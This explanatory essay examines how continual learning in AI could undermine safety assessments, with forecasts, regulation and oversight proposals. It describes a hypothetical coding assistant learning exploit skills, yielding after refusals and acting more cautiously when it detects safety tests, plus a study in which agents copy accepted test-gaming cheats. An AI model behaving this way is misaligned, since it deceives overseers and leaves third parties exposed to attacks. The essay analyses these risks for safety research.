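It is less clear whether an AI can become a good researcher without lasting learning. People learn to judge which ideas are promising by watching many of them fail, while a frozen model starts each project with only the history in its training and notes. But much of the work evidently doesn't require lasting learning. Patel cites Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. The remaining work may be the part that depends most on experience, so this rise is a poor guide to how soon the figure will reach 100%.

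If each ability can produce the other, they have the same indirect reach, like Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence, but they would still close skill gaps differently. An automated researcher could close a gap shared by thousands of workplaces by training a better model, but no experiment in a data centre can reveal which jokes a particular podcast host will like. To close that gap, it would have to build and deploy an AI that learns on the job, or make retraining cheap enough for a developer to do for a single podcast.

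According to the comment about collectives, faster research could compress five to 15 years of work on continual learning into one to three, a fivefold speedup. METR's central estimate of the speedup at Anthropic is twofold, and the top of its range is 2.9. At twice the old pace, ten years of work would still take five. However, the comment assumes that AI will have automated nearly all coding by then, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI, less than a year away.

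### The forecasts so far

Predictions about continual learning have mostly been vaguer than predictions about what AI will achieve. Transformer quotes Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, his colleague Sholto Douglas, and Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy's October 2025 interview with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast was titled "AGI is still a decade away".

| Forecaster | Forecast | Situation in December 2026 |
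|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds of AI learning on the job as well as a person by 2032 | Not yet |
| Amodei, August 2025 | Continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems" | No public solution; he gave no date |
| Douglas, for 2026 | It "gets solved in a satisfying way" | Not in any public model |
| Karpathy, reported January 2026 | "Three or four or five" big papers away | Many papers, no agreed solution |
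| Patel, December 2025 | Companies release something they call continual learning in 2026; human level "may take another 5 to 10 years" | Notes and frequent retraining, but no general-purpose model whose weights change in use |

Douglas's forecast had less than a month left and looked wrong. Someone satisfied with notes and long contexts could defend it, but the best published result on Continual Learning Bench, from models released by April, was about a quarter of the possible gain. Douglas also predicted that robotics would start working much faster than people expected. In late November, laundry-folding robots were still only Erdil's forecast for 2027.

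The predicted arrival of very powerful AI moved much closer during the same year. In the debate that Patel published on November 27, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, meaning that AI would by then be more competent than any human expert. He expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil put the chance at about 20% and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

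Patel's forecast changed the most. In December 2025 he imagined himself saying in 2030 that "we're not at AGI yet", even after a lot of progress on continual learning. By November 2026 he expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. He no longer thought models had to learn like people before they could take over AI research, though he was no more impressed than before with how they learn.

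## What learning during use would do to safety assessments

AI may become powerful without learning during use, but such learning would still affect how developers show that a model is safe. Developers do most of their testing before release, assuming the model will stay the same afterwards.

### The inability argument

The simplest reason to call a model safe is that it can't do the damage. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. For a danger such as breaking into a hospital's computers, it has three premises:

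1. Causing the harm takes a certain skill.
2. Before release, testers tried hard to get the model to show that skill, and it couldn't.
3. The model that people use has no dangerous skills that the tested model lacked.

If all three hold, the model can't cause the harm, whatever its goals are and however cleverly a user words a request.

The premise that a model gains no skills after testing is roughly true when its weights are frozen, but a better harness can still bring out abilities that testers missed, as happened on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, therefore commits the company to treating a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

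A model that learns during use can make that premise false even if nobody changes the harness. The test then shows only that the model lacked the skill on the day it was tested. The argument that a fast learner's gaps are temporary applies equally to dangerous skills and to ordinary ones such as bookkeeping.

For some dangers, developers can no longer argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause harm. OpenAI rates its GPT-6 models "Critical" for their cyber abilities, so it has to rely on safeguards such as refusals. Learning during use could weaken those safeguards too. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that learning changes the same weights that make a model refuse, and nothing separates those weights from the rest.

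### One assistant over six months

In one version of CodeBot, the Oxford essay's coding assistant, the weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. At release it refuses to write malware and isn't very good at exploiting security flaws. It then works for months with security researchers, who discuss such flaws for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting the flaws even though no one intends this.

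The essay gives no figures, but we can calculate some using the learning curve from the study of students, in which each attempt adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of success. Suppose CodeBot solves 5% of a set of hacking tasks at release, its developer considers a 50% success rate dangerous, and CodeBot has 50 relevant sessions a month. A fast learner gains 0.01 in log-odds from each session and a slow one gains 0.001.

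| Months in use | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 28.0% | 6.0% |
| 6 | 51.4% | 6.6% |

The test before release gives both versions the same score. To tell them apart, testers would have to measure how fast CodeBot acquires the skill as well as whether it has it. They could give an isolated copy the kind of experience it would get at work and see how quickly it improves. They could then estimate how long the original result will stay valid:

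sessions until dangerous = (log-odds at the dangerous level − log-odds at release) / gain per session

For the fast learner, this is (0 + 2.94)/0.01, or 294 sessions, which takes just under six months. If 100 copies pooled everything they learned, they would have 5,000 sessions a month and reach 294 in less than two days. Monthly re-testing would therefore work well for a single copy but be useless for the pooled copies, which could reach that total between tests.

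Real learning would be less regular than this, so a short trial might not predict six months of use. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that testers should follow how a system's behaviour develops instead of treating it as a finished product. One way would be to put a copy through a long period of simulated use and train another model to forecast how its behaviour will change. The forecast would fail if small differences in experience led to very different behaviour. To measure how fast a model learns to hack, testers also have to teach a copy to hack, and then keep that copy secure or delete it.

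CodeBot's refusals change as well. Many users who argue with a refusal are professionals with a good reason for asking. If 98 out of every 100 are, and the other two are attackers, a model that learns from users' satisfaction will do best by giving in to all 100. CodeBot may also learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behave more cautiously when it sees one, so a re-test would be a poor guide to its behaviour at work.

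Nobody has observed these changes in a leading model during use, but related changes happen in fine-tuning. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the AI researcher Stephanie Chan (2026) cites a finding that training on harmless, commonly used datasets can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. Chan also describes how someone turned an openly available OpenAI model back into a "base" model by training it on a small collection of web text.

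Current tests are also too expensive to run on every new version of a model that is updated very often. Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. Frequent testing can backfire, because a model that learns from being tested may adapt to the tests.

Chan suggests some checks that need fewer resources. A small program can monitor a model's internal activity for signs of trouble while people use the model. In metamorphic testing, testers change a detail that shouldn't matter and check that the behaviour stays the same. For example, a self-driving car should respect traffic laws equally by day and by night, and testers can check this even after the laws have changed. Chan doesn't expect these methods to be enough, and notes that researchers haven't yet applied them to continual learning.

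### When safety work is no longer the last change

The developer currently makes the last change to a model before people use it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (Subramani et al., 2026) calls this the last-mover advantage and argues that continual learning would remove it.

Learning during use would make filtering the pretraining data a weaker safeguard. A developer can leave out texts about, say, making viruses more dangerous. A user could still paste such texts into a frozen model's context window, but the model can make only limited use of them if it has never studied the subject. (If Byrnes is right about linear algebra, this limit is severe.) A model that changes its weights as it is used could study the subject properly. A provider can check a customer's whole fine-tuning dataset at once, but it couldn't do that with a series of innocent-looking lessons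 given during use.

Behavioural tests would also become less realistic. Automated tools can now test a model in thousands of invented situations. But after months of work, a model that learns during use would have a large store of memories, many of which exist only because of earlier ones. Testers could invent as many memories, but Subramani and colleagues doubt that testers could easily reproduce the way earlier memories led to later ones.

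### How goals could change

Learning during use could also change a model's goals. Before release, developers choose the training tasks and can remove those that reward bad behaviour, but they have far less control over what a job rewards. Subramani and colleagues compare this with people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or better at manipulating others when they work in sales. A model that learned from its sales figures might also get better at manipulating people.

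Reflection could change goals too. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, describes value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. People do this when they start from everyday morality and become utilitarians, who care mainly about maximising welfare. A model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless will meet situations where these aims conflict, and might decide that one of them always comes first. A continual learner could carry that conclusion into all its later work.

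Subramani and colleagues admit that several other researchers disagree with them about this, because a model may need to think about how to achieve its goals without ever questioning the goals themselves. They reply that working out how to reach a goal often means asking whether some smaller goal is worth pursuing, so a model will probably have the habit of questioning goals. That seems plausible for minor goals, but it is a much weaker reason to expect a model to revise its deepest ones.

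If copies share a memory or weight updates, one copy's new values could reach the others. Alex Mallen, whom Subramani and colleagues cite, argues that the values most likely to spread are those that lead a copy to seek long-term influence, since they give it a reason to shape later copies. Some chatbot personas have already spread in a similar way, though indirectly, by persuading users to call them up in many other chats and to post prompts online that would let other people do so.

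### Agents that copy a cheat

The best experimental evidence on spread concerns cheating rather than values. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The agents were forbidden to use tricks to get past the tests and were told to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

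In tests of one OpenAI model, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier work. When the file contained a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Results for other models varied, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even after seeing an accepted cheat.

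The effect mostly didn't last. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 168 agents in each group. Cheating also spread between neighbours in networks of 256 agents, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

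All the models had fixed weights, so the study is strong evidence that agents pick up cheating from their context but weak evidence that they would retain it. A system that trained on whatever its checks accepted might be worse, because the acceptance that encouraged teammates to cheat in the study would also be its training reward. Vaid calls it an open problem whether a cheat that enters a shared memory or a training set does lasting harm. The study already shows that testing a model alone can badly underestimate how often it will cheat in a team.

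### Why notes are easier to check than weights

Subramani and colleagues think most of these risks depend heavily on the kind of update. Updates are readable if people can see what the system has learned, and bounded if they can't take the system arbitrarily far from the version testers examined.

Suppose that CodeBot keeps its lessons in notes and, after several arguments with users, writes this one:

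*WHEN a user says they work in security, THEN write the exploit they ask for.*

A reviewer, or another model, can find the line, see what is wrong with it and delete it. If CodeBot had learned the same thing by training an adapter, the lesson would be spread over many thousands of numbers and mixed with everything else CodeBot learned that week. The developer could remove the whole adapter but would lose the useful lessons too. The Oxford essay compares removing just the harmful part to brain surgery and says nobody knows how to do it reliably.

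Readable notes also let a filter check what the system has kept instead of everything it has seen. But notes that are harmless individually can combine into a dangerous skill. Text files are also easy to copy, so an agent could pass on everything it had learned without anyone having to steal a model's weights.

To limit changes in weights, a developer could measure how far the model has moved and re-test it when the distance passes a threshold. However, a distance averaged over all requests can hide a dangerous change. Suppose one request in 10,000 asks for help with an attack, and CodeBot's chance of helping rises from 1% to 99% while its other answers stay the same. The KL divergence, a measure of this distance, is about 4.5 on those requests, which is very large, but only 0.00045 when averaged over all requests. Developers would therefore need to measure the distance separately on dangerous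 requests.

The Oxford essay also suggests looking inside the model. If researchers knew which 50 features of a network produced its refusals, they could check those 50 after every batch of updates. This could reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed, but current methods are designed for networks that stay the same.

### What the rules require after a change

*California SB 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, have nearly the same rule for advanced AI. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

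Neither law defines how much change is substantial. Both require large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide. So a developer largely writes its own re-testing rule, although New York can fine it up to $1 million the first time it fails to follow its framework and up to $3 million for later failures.

Safety assessments could miss changes that build up in small steps. Cursor can replace a model every five hours, which would produce nearly 900 versions in six months. The last version could be very different from the first even if each was almost identical to the one before. A sensible framework would compare every version with the most recent one that had a full set of tests.

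The laws also define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later training by the developer. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 are below that threshold. A model with a trillion weights that learned from a billion tokens a day would use about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, or 2% of the threshold, so it could learn a great deal without crossing it.

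In the Lawfare article *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) argued that continual learning would make the computing power used in training a less reliable guide to what a model can do, and would make responsibility harder to assign. In his example, a developer builds a model that doesn't discriminate, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but may be the least able of the three to notice it. Regulators could monitor each customer's copy continuously, but this would reduce privacy.

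Company policies are mostly written for models that change occasionally. OpenAI has committed to updating its risk report for models covered by the European Union's AI Act if, for example, further training materially changes what a model can do. Every six months, it decides whether the report needs updating for its most capable models, and it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risk has changed. The fast version of CodeBot would become dangerous just before the first six-month check. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a similar commitment by Anthropic to publish a risk report on all its public models every three to six months.

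### Reasons to think the problem is manageable

A model that learns in use can also learn to behave better. If CodeBot started helping attackers, its developer might be able to correct it within hours instead of waiting for the next version. Subramani and colleagues mention that a model could get a little character training every day before going back to work. They think it is unclear whether methods that teach skills well will teach values equally well. A model with a better memory of its past actions could also explain them better, if it was honest.

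Slow learning would leave time for tests. The slow version of CodeBot gains less than two percentage points in six months, so its developer could re-test it once a year. But an AI that learns slowly is also less useful. If an AI could close almost any gap in its skills within weeks, as the idea of a keystone capability suggests, a test every six months would come too late.

Chan suggests that an AI might learn new facts quickly while its central values stay nearly fixed. The human brain seems to do something similar, absorbing new information quickly when it fits what a person already knows and more gradually when it doesn't. Nobody has shown how to make a large model learn this way.

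Subramani and colleagues think companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public the riskiest kind of learner, a system with opaque, unbounded updates, especially if a system that learns through notes can do most office jobs. Competition could change that if open-weight developers released unbounded learners that were much more capable. Some research might require an unbounded learner, in which case a company could keep it for internal use and regularly release frozen copies after testing them.

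That would largely restore the inability argument for public use of the system, but not for the company's own use. The California and New York rules on release reports apply only when a developer makes a model available to others. For internal use, large developers must send the state a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment, normally every three months. If CodeBot learned at the rate of the 100 pooled copies, it would become dangerous in the first two days of that three-month period.
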